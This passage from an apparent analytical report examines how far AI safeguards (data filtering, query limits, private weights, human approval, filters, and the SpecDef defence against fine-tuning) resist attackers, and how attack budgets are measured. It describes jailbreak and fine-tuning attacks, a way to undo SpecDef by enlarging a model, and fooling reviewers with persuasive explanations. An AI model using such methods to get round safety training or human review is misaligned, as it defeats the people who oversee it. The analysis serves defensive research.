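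Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts that someone gives it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit-breaking, a form of further training that scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, made the models resist answering even then. No model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract. If the attacker can find the facts with a search engine, though, the model may add little.

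The defence therefore assumes that the attacker can't get the knowledge elsewhere, rather than that the attacker's compute is limited. If the knowledge is public, the defence can only assume that collecting it takes time and expertise. *Deep Ignorance* mentions that a comparatively harmless set of documents and test questions on weapons-related subjects cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggests that good data, more than compute, may become the limit for attackers. A rich attacker can pay to overcome this practical obstacle.

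Private knowledge is better protected, but some of it may follow from public facts. An attacker with unlimited compute might predict an unpublished laboratory result by simulating the experiment from known physics. They couldn't calculate a random password, or which of two equally good methods a laboratory happened to choose. Only secrets like these last two are safe in Shannon's sense, meaning safe against unlimited compute, although no real attacker could run most of the simulations either.

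For closed models, *Deep Ignorance* proposes a way to reduce the loss to legitimate users. A provider could keep sensitive knowledge out of the weights, store it in a separate database, and let the model consult the database only for users the provider trusts. The provider would then have to choose those users correctly and keep the database from leaking.

### Limits on queries

A provider that limits how many requests each customer can make, and closes the accounts of people who misuse the model, is copying the phone lock. To see how much protection this gives, let p be the chance that a single prompt gets a harmful answer. The prompt fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

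1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is 1 in 100,000. An attacker with 100 tries succeeds with a probability of about 0.1 per cent, the same as the thief with ten guesses at the phone. With a million tries the probability is 99.995 per cent. The table adds an attacker whose prompts are a thousand times better:

| Tries | Chance of success if p is 1 in 100,000 | Chance of success if p is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
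| 10 | 0.01% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | almost 100% |

Real attempts are rarely independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps rewording a hopeless idea will do worse. But for any fixed p above zero, the chance of success approaches 100 per cent as the number of tries grows. Unlimited queries therefore defeat any safeguard that occasionally fails at random, even if the attacker has very little compute.

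A limit on each account is weak if accounts are easy to open. Someone who opens 10,000 accounts with 100 queries each has a million tries. If p is 1 in 100,000 and the provider wants to keep the attacker's chance below 1 per cent, it can allow about 1,000 tries in total, or ten accounts' worth. The provider therefore has to recognise when many accounts belong to one person or group. Checking identity documents or payment details helps, though criminals can use stolen ones.

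Compute can affect p, even though it doesn't appear in the formula, because an attacker can use it to practise on a similar model. If practice raises p from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, then 100 tries succeed 63 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent. An attacker with an exact copy of the system might need only one query. Practising on a second phone wouldn't help the thief, because the two codes are random and unrelated. But the weaknesses of two language models may well be related, since developers train them on similar text with similar methods. The limit on queries therefore works only if practice elsewhere doesn't improve the attacker's prompts too much.

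Limits also inconvenience honest customers. A company that uses a model to sort a million documents can't work with 100 queries. Account bans add the risk of false alarms, which grows according to the same formula. A provider might have a million innocent customers who make 1,000 requests each, and a filter that wrongly flags one harmless request in 100,000. If one flag is enough for a ban, about 1 per cent of the customers, or 10,000 people, will lose their accounts. The provider can wait for several flags before it acts, but that also gives attackers more tries.

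### Weights that stay private

If a developer never releases a model's weights and doesn't sell fine-tuning, outsiders can't tamper with that model, however much compute they have. The richest attackers can still train their own. Withholding the weights protects the model only if nobody steals or leaks them for as long as the model is dangerous, because a single theft or leak ends the protection permanently.

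Secret sharing can help protect stored weights. A developer could encrypt them and divide the key among five employees, so that any three can unlock the model but a single dishonest one can't. But a computer needs usable weights to run the model, and a service runs all day, so an intruder who gets into that computer doesn't need the pieces of the key. The encryption would also normally depend on limits to the attacker's compute, since a one-time pad would need a key as large as the model.

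Keeping weights private restricts people who would have used them for good purposes. Outside researchers can't examine the model's internal workings or test changes to it, and customers with confidential data have to send it to the provider. *Deep Ignorance* also lists spreading power among more people as a benefit of open models.

### Approval by a person

Some AI models can act as agents, carrying out tasks such as sending emails, running programs or buying goods. A developer can require a person's approval before an agent takes certain actions. An attacker who tricks the agent into trying to order a dangerous chemical still needs that approval, and unlimited compute doesn't give the attacker the authority to approve the order.

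This protection works only if there is no way around the approval step. An attacker with unlimited compute would find any programming error in the software that enforces this step, so the software has to be correct or the agent has to lack the means to act by itself. An attacker who runs their own copy of an open-weight model can leave the step out.

The reviewer also has to recognise a harmful action. An interactive proof limits the chance that a verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover writes, but no theorem limits the chance that a convincing explanation misleads a tired employee. An attacker could use a lot of compute to search for explanations that people tend to believe. Reviewers are probably safer if they judge the action itself, such as what the agent would buy and where it would be delivered, and ignore the agent's explanation.

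Requiring several approvals makes it harder to bribe or fool the reviewers, but slows everything down. Shamir describes the same trade-off for company cheques. Letting any executive sign alone is convenient but easy to misuse, while requiring all of them to sign is safe but inconvenient. If three signatures are required, a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. Shamir also warns that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group.

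If a reviewer spends 30 seconds deciding whether to approve each action, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day needs more than eight hours of review a day. Developers will therefore want to require approval only for a few obviously risky actions, but an attacker may then be able to do the same damage through many small actions that nobody reviews.

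## What has been proved about attackers with limited compute

Most encryption in everyday use can't stop an attacker with unlimited compute, so cryptographers instead bound an attacker's chance of success for a given amount of computation. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker who runs for time t or less succeeds with probability above ε. "Time" counts steps of computation, so it is closer to FLOPs than to hours. If the attacker has to choose between two possible messages, a blind guess is right half the time, so ε bounds how far the attacker's chance exceeds one half.

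The definition needs to limit both the attacker's time and its probability of success, because an attacker with enough time can try every key, and one with very little time may still guess the right key.

Cryptographers often combine t and ε into one figure. A scheme has n bits of security if t divided by ε is at least 2^n for every attack. Suppose the key is 128 random bits and the attacker can do no better than test keys one by one. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 keys. A machine that tests 10^18 keys a second would test about 3.2 × 10^25 in a year, so its chance of finding the key in that time is about one in 11 trillion. With an 80-bit key, the same machine would try every key in 14 days. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost no work for honest users.

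Theorists often study how security grows with the key length n instead of giving specific numbers. They call an attacker efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. They call a probability negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of n. Most theorems about attacks on machine learning are of this type, so a developer can't use them to calculate how many FLOPs a particular system would withstand.

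### What the numbers rest on

Proving outright that short keys can resist every efficient attacker would also prove that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Cryptographers usually assume instead that a particular problem cannot be solved quickly, such as finding the prime factors of a large number. They then give a reduction, a procedure that would turn any successful attack on a scheme into a fast solution to that problem. If the problem is hard, no such attack exists. The reduction may lose some security. If it has to run the attack about a million times (2^20), a problem with 128 bits of hardness guarantees only 108 bits for the scheme.

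The compute figure for the hard problem itself is based on the best known algorithm. For example, if a 40-digit number is the product of two 20-digit primes, finding them by dividing by one number after another takes up to 10^20 divisions, or about 3,000 years at a billion divisions a second. A modern factoring program takes about a second on the same computer. Someone who knew only the slow method would overestimate the compute an attacker needs by a factor of about a hundred billion.

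In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company had found mathematical flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, while testing its unreleased models. The flaws "have always existed", so the accepted estimates of t had been too high all along. The companies did not name the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics, do not share the weaknesses. Both companies still moved their own planned switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

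A smaller example had become public in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher in which sender and receiver share a key. Human Progress' *AI Model Finds New Flaws in Weakened Encryption* puts the attack at 200 to 1,000 times faster than earlier human work, a loss of about 8 to 10 bits of security. It doesn't affect systems in use. Attacks like this can also increase confidence in whatever survives them. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted, the cryptographer Matthew Green called this an ideal time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is still moving to new ones. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems that codes rely on.

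### Classifiers that only an unbounded attacker can fool

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, asked whether machine learning could benefit from an attacker's limited compute, as cryptography does. They studied classifiers, programs that give each input a label, such as the meaning of a traffic sign in a photograph. Small changes to the input can often make a classifier give the wrong label.

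They define security as a game. A learner trains a classifier on sample data. The attacker then gets a fresh input with its correct label, may query the classifier, and may change a limited number of the input's bits. The attacker wins if the classifier gives the changed input a wrong label without flagging it as suspicious.

The main theorem of Garg and colleagues applies to any classifier with a low error rate α on ordinary inputs and a much higher error rate β when an unbounded attacker tampers with them. They use it to construct a related problem where efficient attackers can't raise the error rate noticeably above α, even if they can change a fixed fraction of the bits, but an unbounded attacker can still raise it to at least β.

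The proof uses digital signatures, short codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. Every input carries a signature, and the new classifier rejects an input whose signature doesn't match. An attacker who alters an input must therefore forge a signature, which no efficient attacker can do. An unbounded attacker can try every possible signature until one fits. Each input also carries the key for checking its signature, written in an error-correcting code so that an attacker can't substitute another key by changing a few bits. The theorem assumes that some functions are easy to compute but take exponentially long to reverse.

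A classifier can't always reject suspicious inputs. A self-driving car, for example, has to react to the sign in front of it. For such cases, Garg and colleagues built an example in which the classifier always gives a label. The correct label is 1 if the input came with a valid signature and 0 if it didn't. Efficient attackers almost never cause an error, but an attacker with unlimited compute can forge a signature for every input labelled 0, which makes half of all the answers wrong.

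Limits on compute don't help every defender. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, which shows that efficient attackers can still find damaging changes when the parts of an input vary independently of each other and the attacker is limited in how many parts it can change. Garg and colleagues left open whether natural tasks such as image recognition allow the kind of protection they constructed.

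Signatures are also poorly suited to stopping jailbreaks. A signature shows that a text comes unaltered from a known source, but the user writes the jailbreak, and the user's own messages would carry valid signatures. At most, signatures could protect text that others could alter before it reaches the model, such as a developer's instructions.

The paper's converse result probably matters more for AI safeguards. Suppose a classifier resists efficient attackers noticeably better than unbounded ones, and that inputs are easy to generate and changes to them are easy to measure. Finding a small change that fools the classifier is then a puzzle that has a solution more often than efficient algorithms find one, and anyone can check a proposed solution by running the classifier. Garg and colleagues combine many of these puzzles to obtain ones that almost always have a solution but that efficient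 algorithms almost never solve. In this game, a defence that holds against limited attackers but not unbounded ones must therefore contain a computationally hard problem, even if its designer didn't intend it to.

### Answering safely without spotting the attack

A classifier has one correct answer for each input, but a language model can give many acceptable answers to the same prompt. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* that this difference affects which defences are possible. They compared detection, where the defender must flag every input the trained model would get wrong, with mitigation, where the defender may work out a new answer and must flag the input only if that answer is wrong. In both cases, the defender may flag ordinary inputs only rarely.

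For classifiers, a defender who can detect attacks can also mitigate them, and vice versa. A defender who can detect attacks can return the model's own answer together with the flag. A defender who can mitigate them can compare the new answer with the model's and flag the input if they differ. This works because two correct labels must agree. Good essays on the same subject differ, so a defender who flagged every difference would flag nearly everything.

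Gluch and Goldwasser then constructed a text-generating task for which mitigation works and detection provably fails. They measure resources in training examples. If the trainer uses K examples, mitigation needs only about √K new ones when the attack arrives, or roughly a thousand if the trainer used a million. Detection fails even if the detector may use K², K³ or any other fixed power of K examples and the attacker uses only a few.

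In this task, questions come in levels of difficulty, and a model needs roughly k examples to handle questions up to level k. A correct answer to any question is a somewhat harder question, so the attacker can use the model's answers to reach a question just beyond its ability. Half the questions are encrypted, so a detector can't tell hard ones from easy ones. But the attacker's question is only a little too hard for the model, and a defender with some fresh examples can answer it without decrypting it. The proof assumes encryption that allows calculation on encrypted data, short proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true, and signatures that efficient attackers can't forge.

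A later version of the paper measures compute instead of the number of examples. On a similar task, an attacker can defeat any fixed model that takes little enough compute to run. But attackers with about as much compute as the trainer can't defeat a defender who uses roughly the square root of the training compute while answering. That defender does a separate calculation without using the trained model, so the theorem is weak evidence that letting a language model reason for longer makes it safer. For jailbreaks, the analogous strategy would be to write a reply that is harmless whether or not the prompt is an attack. This wouldn't require recognising the attack first, but the theorem doesn't show how to write such a reply.

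### Filters with less compute than the model they guard

Providers want filters that use much less compute than the model, since every request has to pass through them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* proves that it can be impossible to design such a filter to stop every attack. Its main theorem doesn't require the attacker and the model to share a secret, unlike the theorem about secret keys.

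In the theorem, the filter may query the model as part of its own training but can't inspect the weights, and it must let ordinary prompts through with high probability. There must also be many different ordinary prompts. Under these conditions, for any source of ordinary prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell from ordinary ones. Producing the harmful prompts takes about as much computing as producing ordinary ones.

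The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. The maker of such a puzzle can produce it quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of computing to solve it, and extra machines don't help because each step depends on the one before. Roughly, the model has time to compute something about the prompt that the filter doesn't have time to compute.

The theorem would not apply if a provider gave the filter as much compute as the model, which would roughly double the running cost. The paper objects that the provider might then use the filter in place of the model, and would have to ensure that the filter was safe. This objection seems hasty, because a provider may be able to train a large program to judge answers more reliably than it can train a model to refuse. The extra cost may be worth paying for a high-risk subject.

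Filters that check the model's answers have more information than filters that check prompts, but a related theorem limits them too. For every model, there is a second model with a similar running time whose answers are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart. This holds even if the filter uses more compute than the model. The standard of harm is artificial, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. The paper compares applying this standard to seeing whether a complicated plan causes harm in the real world, when its consequences are hard to foresee, as with a business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. The theorem is less relevant to answers that an expert would immediately recognise as dangerous.

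The paper acknowledges that the model in its main proof may behave in a contrived way, but notes that attacks that first looked artificial have later caused real losses. Its example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that cost more than $60 million in 2016. This is a reason to look for such weaknesses in existing models, but it doesn't show that they have them. The theorem also depends on the cryptography. The original time-lock puzzle relies on large numbers being hard to factor, so a fast factoring method would let the filter solve it too. Newer puzzles rely on a different problem.

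### How SpecDef slows fine-tuning

An attacker who has the weights can ignore filters and fine-tune the model. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues explain what determines how many fine-tuning steps an attack needs, build a defence that increases that number, and prove limits on this type of defence.

Fine-tuning lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the training examples. At each step, the computer calculates which direction lowers the loss and moves the weights that way. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Where the loss curves sharply, a large move overshoots the lowest point and can leave the model with a higher loss than before.

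Consider a model with two weights, a and b, and a loss of ½(La² + b²), where L is the curvature in the direction of a. With learning rate η, each step multiplies a by 1 − ηL and b by 1 − η. If η is greater than 2/L, a gets further from zero at every step and training fails. If η is 1/L, a reaches zero in one step, but b shrinks only by a fraction 1/L per step. Sharp curvature in the direction of a therefore slows learning in the direction of b. Reducing b to 1 per cent of its starting value takes about 460 steps when L is 100 and about 46,000 when L is 10,000.

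The loss of a real model is far more complicated, but standard theorems also link the number of steps to curvature. For a bowl-shaped loss, the best possible method that uses only slopes is guaranteed to come within δ of the lowest loss after

√(2Ld²/δ) − 1

steps, where L is an upper limit on the curvature and d is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. A ten-thousandfold increase in L multiplies this number by about a hundred. A defender could also try to increase d, but a pre-trained model already starts close to good weights for most tasks, and Rosati and colleagues report that attempts to move it further away have not worked.

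In practice, the slowdown is more abrupt because computers store numbers with limited precision. Many language models stop learning if the learning rate falls below about one in a million. If the curvature is so high that any rate above that would wreck the model, the attacker has no workable setting left.

The defence, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), raises the curvature without changing the model's outputs. A tiny model might multiply its input by 3 and then by 1. With a multiplier of 10,000, SpecDef would change these two weights to 30,000 and 0.0001. The output would still be three times the input, but adding 0.0001 to the second weight would now double the output. For an input of 1 and a loss of half the squared error, the curvature in the direction of the second weight would rise from 9 to 900 million.

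The layers of a real model are matrices, and the singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a number α, and inserts a layer next to each one to cancel the effect. Rosati and colleagues proved that the largest curvature of the loss is at least a layer's largest singular value times factors that depend on the rest of the network. Unless those factors are close to zero, a defender can raise the curvature to any level by choosing a large enough α.

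They tested SpecDef on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, after another method had removed its knowledge of dangerous biology. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the model's score on a test of that knowledge above 60 per cent in 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α at 10,000, the model broke down at all five learning rates, in all three repetitions, without relearning the subject. Three fine-tuning methods that account for curvature also failed once α was high enough. Scores on general tests changed by at most about one percentage point, even with α at a billion.

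Too small a multiplier α can speed up the attack. On gpt-oss-20b, a model with about 20 billion parameters, fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate tested took 580 steps to reach the attacker's target without SpecDef, but only about 16 with α at 1,000. At least one of those runs badly damaged the model's general fluency. Steeper slopes produce larger updates, which speed up training unless they overshoot. With α at 10,000, every run broke down.

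SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. A hospital adapting the model to its own documents would face the same obstacle as an attacker, and would lose one of the main benefits of open weights. Rosati and colleagues hope later methods can restrict the effect to particular kinds of data.

### Why the attacker's cost grows so slowly

The attackers in those tests did nothing to counter SpecDef. To find out what an informed attacker could do, Rosati and colleagues first proved that, under standard assumptions about a network's other parts, a defender can raise curvature without limit and keep the outputs unchanged only by changing the weight matrices. They then proved that an attacker can undo the increase by enlarging the model. If the largest singular value in any layer is M, making the model about k times as large is enough to reduce that value to the k-th root of M.

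Suppose that fine-tuning works normally as long as no singular value exceeds 100. The attacker then needs M^(1/k) to be at most 100, so k has to be at least log M / log 100:

| Largest singular value after the defence | Size of the attacker's model |
|---|---|
| 10^4 | 2 times the original |
| 10^8 | 4 times |
| 10^16 | 8 times |
| 10^32 | 16 times |

To double the compute the attacker needs, the defender has to square M. This soon becomes impossible, because the number formats in which language models usually run can't hold values above about 3 × 10^38. In this example, the defender can therefore never force the attacker to use a model more than about 20 times the original size. With encryption, by contrast, the attacker's work grows exponentially with the length of the key. Doubling a key from 64 to 128 bits multiplies the work of trying every key by 2^64, or about 18 billion billion.

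The experiments agree with the theorem when SpecDef protects a single layer. Raising α from 100,000 to a billion increased the k that the attacker needed only from 2 to 4. When SpecDef covered every layer of the 360-million-parameter model, the attacker's requirement grew faster, to about ten times the size. Rosati and colleagues explain that even moderate stretching compounds across many layers, since each multiplies the effect of the others.

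Even a tenfold increase in fine-tuning compute is small compared with the compute used for pre-training. For the invented model with 10 billion parameters, it would raise the compute for fine-tuning on a million tokens from a millionth to a hundred-thousandth of the pre-training compute. An attacker also needs to know about the enlargement and carry it out correctly, which may stop unskilled people. But if someone publishes the resulting model or a program that automates the work, other attackers no longer need that skill.

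The theorem covers only defences that slow down fine-tuning by changing the curvature. It doesn't apply to filtering the pre-training text, since an attacker who enlarges a model still has to supply the knowledge the model never learned. Rosati and colleagues point to hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running, and to functional encryption, which lets people compute chosen results from encrypted data without seeing the data. Both would make an open-weight model less open by restricting what people can do with the weights. A defence outside the theorem could still fail against prompt attacks or distillation, which the theorem doesn't address.

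### The missing hard problem

No proof shows that breaking an AI safeguard is as hard as factoring, or as any other problem that experts accept as hard. Rosati and colleagues observe that earlier methods of resisting fine-tuning came with no theoretical guarantees, and their own guarantee fails against an informed attacker. If a developer reports that a safeguard survived a thousand fine-tuning steps, an attacker might still break it with less compute by changing only the learning rate, without a breakthrough on any famous problem.

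When safeguards don't rely on a shared problem, testing one provides little evidence about the next. Each failed attempt to find a fast way to factor large numbers adds some confidence in every scheme that relies on factoring, but a failed attempt to fine-tune one protected model is evidence mainly about that model and that way of fine-tuning it. Anthropic and OpenAI say that in cryptography, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Most AI models aren't on the market long enough to earn much trust this way, and each new model has to earn it again.

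Finding a suitable problem may be difficult because developers want language models to learn easily. A cryptographer can choose a key at random, and the key has no other purpose. A safeguard against biological weapons has to make it hard to learn how to make pathogens more dangerous while keeping it easy to learn about vaccines, and the two subjects share a lot of biology.

A quick test for success would also help. In Garg and colleagues' game, a computer can immediately check whether the classifier gave a wrong label, so anyone who claims to have broken the defence can prove it by playing. No such check exists for a model's instructions for making a weapon. Researchers use multiple-choice questions as a substitute, but the results can overstate or understate how much the model would help an attacker.

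Developers can use ordinary cryptography around a model, for example to encrypt stored weights or sign a reviewer's approval of an agent's action. Those parts have as many bits of security as the cryptographic scheme they use. For refusal training or unlearning, the only available value of t is the largest compute budget with which people have attacked the safeguard and failed, and an untried attack may succeed with less compute.

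## Steps, tokens, FLOPs, dollars and hours as units of an attack budget

Researchers use different units to measure the attacks that a safeguard has survived. One paper gives training steps and another gives queries, while a government may want the price in dollars. Converting between these units takes extra information, which a paper may not give.

| Unit | What it measures | What it leaves out | Where it suits |
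|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | How often the attacker adjusts the weights | Batch size, text length, model size | Runs that are otherwise identical |
| Examples | How much data the attacker has to collect | Text length, repeated passes over the data | Subjects where data is scarce |
| Tokens | How much text the model processes | Model size | Different attacks on one model |
| FLOPs | Computing work | Data, skill, memory, access | Tampering attacks on different models |
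| GPU-hours | Time on a chip | Which chip, and how well the attack uses it | Planning or checking a red team's work |
| Dollars | What the attacker pays | Changes in price, and often labour | Comparing an attack with what real attackers can afford |
| Queries | Requests to a model | Length of each request, work between requests | Prompt attacks on a service |
| Human hours | Labour | How skilled the people are | Attacks that people work out by hand |
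| Share of pre-training compute | How close the attack comes to retraining | The actual cost | Judging the gap between tampering and retraining |

### Steps, examples and tokens

In one training step, the computer processes a batch of examples and then adjusts the weights once. With the usual estimate of six FLOPs per parameter for each token, a run takes

6 × parameters × steps × batch size × tokens per example

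Someone who reports only "1,000 steps" leaves out the batch size, the number of tokens per example and, unless the model is known, the number of parameters. On a model with 1 billion parameters, 1,000 steps with batches of 8 examples and 128 tokens per example take about 6 × 10^15 FLOPs. On a model with 70 billion parameters, 1,000 steps with batches of 128 examples and 2,048 tokens per example take 1.1 × 10^20 FLOPs, about 18,000 times as much.

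The compute needed for a given number of steps also varies between attacks on the same model. Qi and colleagues attacked a model with 8 billion parameters that Tamirisa and colleagues had protected, and estimated the compute with a profiler, a program that counts a computer's operations as it runs. A run of 1,000 steps took 4.4 × 10^17 FLOPs with 32 examples per batch and 8.9 × 10^17 with 64. On another dataset, also with 64 examples per batch, 1,000 steps took 2.5 × 10^18, presumably because the texts were longer. The profiler counts only the main operations, so these figures are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

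An attack with fewer steps can use more compute. Qi and colleagues also tested RepNoise, a defence that tries to turn a model's internal processing of harmful text into noise. One attack trained on 1,000 examples in batches of four, which took 250 steps and used 8.8 × 10^15 FLOPs. Another went through 100 examples 25 times in batches of 64, which took only about 50 steps but used 4.2 × 10^16 FLOPs, nearly five times as many.

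The number of examples is still worth knowing, because an attacker who can't find 1,000 suitable examples may be able to find 100.

### One attack converted into FLOPs, hours and dollars

Take an attack of 1,000 steps with 64 examples per batch on a model with 8 billion parameters. The conversion needs these assumptions:

- The attacker adjusts all the weights, and each example is 256 tokens long. Tamirisa and colleagues give this limit for two of their biology datasets, but no limit for the dataset that Qi and colleagues used in most of their attacks on the model.
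- The attacker rents Nvidia H100 chips, which have a top speed of about 10^15 FLOPs per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The attack achieves 40 per cent of that speed.
- The rent is $2.74 per chip per hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives this figure for mid-October 2026, from an index of actual transactions.

The calculation then runs as follows:

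1. 1,000 steps × 64 examples × 256 tokens = 16.4 million tokens.
2. 6 × 8 billion parameters × 16.4 million tokens = 7.9 × 10^17 FLOPs.
3. 7.9 × 10^17 FLOPs at 4 × 10^14 per second = about 1,970 seconds, or 33 minutes on one chip.
4. 0.55 hours × $2.74 = $1.50.

The result in FLOPs is close to the 8.9 × 10^17 that Qi and colleagues measured for a run with the same number of steps, batch size and model. If the examples were 512 tokens long, every figure would double, to 1.6 × 10^18 FLOPs, a little over an hour and $3. The rental price matters less than the example length, since at the median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, which EconoTimes also reports, the cost of the shorter run would rise to $1.93.

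One H100 doesn't have enough memory for this attack. Adjusting every weight with the usual software takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for this model, and the chip has 80. Qi and colleagues used four. If the work divides evenly, four chips finish in about eight minutes at the same total cost.

Suppose the developer pre-trained the model on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, so the attack uses about one millionth of the pre-training compute, or two millionths with the longer examples. At the same speed and rental price, pre-training would take 500,000 chip-hours and cost about $1.4 million.

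An attack's share of pre-training compute is the attacker's tokens divided by the developer's, because the six and the number of parameters cancel out. But the share therefore depends on how many tokens the developer chose to train on, which has nothing to do with the attack. If the developer had used 1.5 trillion tokens instead, the same $1.50 attack would have a share ten times larger. The share is most useful alongside the number of FLOPs.

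### What a single run leaves out

The $1.50 pays for one run by someone who already knows which settings to use. Tamirisa and colleagues tested their biology safeguard with 28 combinations of settings. Most of these attacks ran for 1,000 steps, some ran for 5,000, and the batch sizes varied. Together they amount to about 37 runs of the size calculated above. The researchers also repeated each attack three times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, which makes about 111 runs:

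| | FLOPs | Chip-hours | Cost | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 7.9 × 10^17 | 0.55 | $1.50 | 1 millionth |
| 28 combinations, once each | 2.9 × 10^19 | 20 | $55 | 40 millionths |
| 28 combinations, three times each | 8.7 × 10^19 | 61 | $166 | 120 millionths |

These totals assume 256 tokens per example, so they are too low if some datasets had longer texts. Still, a red team could describe its work as "1,000-step attacks" whether it had spent $1.50 or $150. Both amounts are tiny compared with the cost of pre-training.

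Running many attacks doesn't guarantee variety. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 combinations used the same fine-tuning approach on the same dataset, with different settings. A red team can spend most of its compute on near-repeats and miss an attack that would have worked on the first try.

Repetition can still help when results depend on chance. Qi and colleagues ran some attacks five times and found that a defence could survive one run and fail in another. If an attack works one time in five, the attacker needs five runs on average, or $7.50 in the example. Reporting only the successful run would understate the attack's cost, and reporting only a failed run would overstate the defence's strength.

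A table of attacks leaves out some of the search that produced it. Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of their attacks early on and added others that they found could break intermediate versions of the safeguard. The 28 combinations don't include the ideas they tried and dropped, or the hours they spent thinking. Labour can cost more than compute. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, one eight-hour day costs more than 500 runs.

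Data can be harder to get than compute. Tamirisa and colleagues ran only 24 kinds of attack for chemistry and cybersecurity because they couldn't obtain a separate dataset as good as their biology one, and more chips wouldn't have changed that. According to *Deep Ignorance*, the documents and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, which would pay for over 130,000 runs at $1.50 each.

Skill affects the result without changing the compute much. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing models against jailbreaks, corrects several errors in how earlier software prepared text for the model. On some models these corrections raised attack success rates by up to 28 per cent, with the same weights, data and attack method. Similarly, Qi and colleagues found that a widely used training program gave more reliable fine-tuning attacks than the code that came with the defences. A red team with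 faulty software may therefore report a large budget but learn little about the defence.

Later attackers can avoid most of these costs. If a red team publishes its best settings, the next attacker can skip the search and pay only for one run, plus the data if the red team kept it private. It makes sense to report the cost of finding an attack separately from the cost of repeating it. The cost of finding it affects whether anyone will break the safeguard, and the cost of repeating it affects how many people can do so afterwards.

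*AdversariaLLM* makes a related distinction for prompt attacks, between the resources used to find a prompt and those used to collect the model's answers to it. The GCG attack uses most of its resources to find the prompt, while Best-of-N uses few on the prompt and collects a very large number of answers. An attacker can reuse a GCG prompt for as long as it works, but has to repeat most of the work each time with Best-of-N.

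### FLOPs as the common unit

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should compare attacks by their FLOPs. Security engineers have long measured a system's strength by its work factor, the effort needed to break it, and the paper calls for an equivalent in AI safety. The same attack can take far longer on one chip or software setup than on another, but it needs about the same number of FLOPs on both. FLOPs can also be added up across all the models in a prompt attack, which may include the target, a second model that rewrites the prompts and a third that judges the answers.

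Counting only queries can hide large differences in compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues gave several attacks the same limit of ten queries and measured the average compute needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. Against one 8-billion-parameter model, an attack based on ready-made templates needed about 26 trillion FLOPs. GCG needed about 504 trillion, nearly twenty times as much.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a query. *AdversariaLLM* counts every forward pass through the model. GCG evaluates 128 candidate prompts in each round, but Ehghaghi and colleagues count the round as one query, so ten of their queries would be more than a thousand by *AdversariaLLM*'s count.

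FLOPs are also useful because researchers can compare them with the compute needed for retraining, which limits how much protection a safeguard can give. Legislators have used FLOPs to set limits for fine-tuning.

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that hours, energy and dollars all follow from FLOPs once the hardware and the contract are known, so a ranking by FLOPs carries over to those units. This is true only if the attacks use the hardware about equally efficiently, and estimates of time based on FLOPs can be far off. By their formula, ten rounds of GCG on each of 200 requests take about 5 × 10^17 FLOPs for a model with 8 billion parameters. They used Nvidia L40S chips, which have a top speed of about 3.6 × 10^14 FLOPs per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, the attack would take about an hour. Their GCG runs took 3 to 10 hours, depending on the size of the model. The ranking by hours still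 matched the ranking by FLOPs, since the attacks that needed fewer FLOPs took only half an hour to an hour, but two attacks with similar FLOPs could easily rank in the opposite order by hours.

FLOPs are also a poor guide to what kind of machine an attacker needs. Qi and colleagues tried a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It took 7.1 × 10^17 FLOPs, only a fifth less than adjusting all the weights. But it needs much less memory, so an attacker may be able to run it on one cheap chip instead of several expensive ones.

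For attacks on closed services, FLOPs are often impossible to calculate because the provider doesn't publish the model's size. They would also matter little to the attacker, who pays by the token and worries about losing the account. Someone who writes jailbreaks by hand may spend weeks and use almost no compute.

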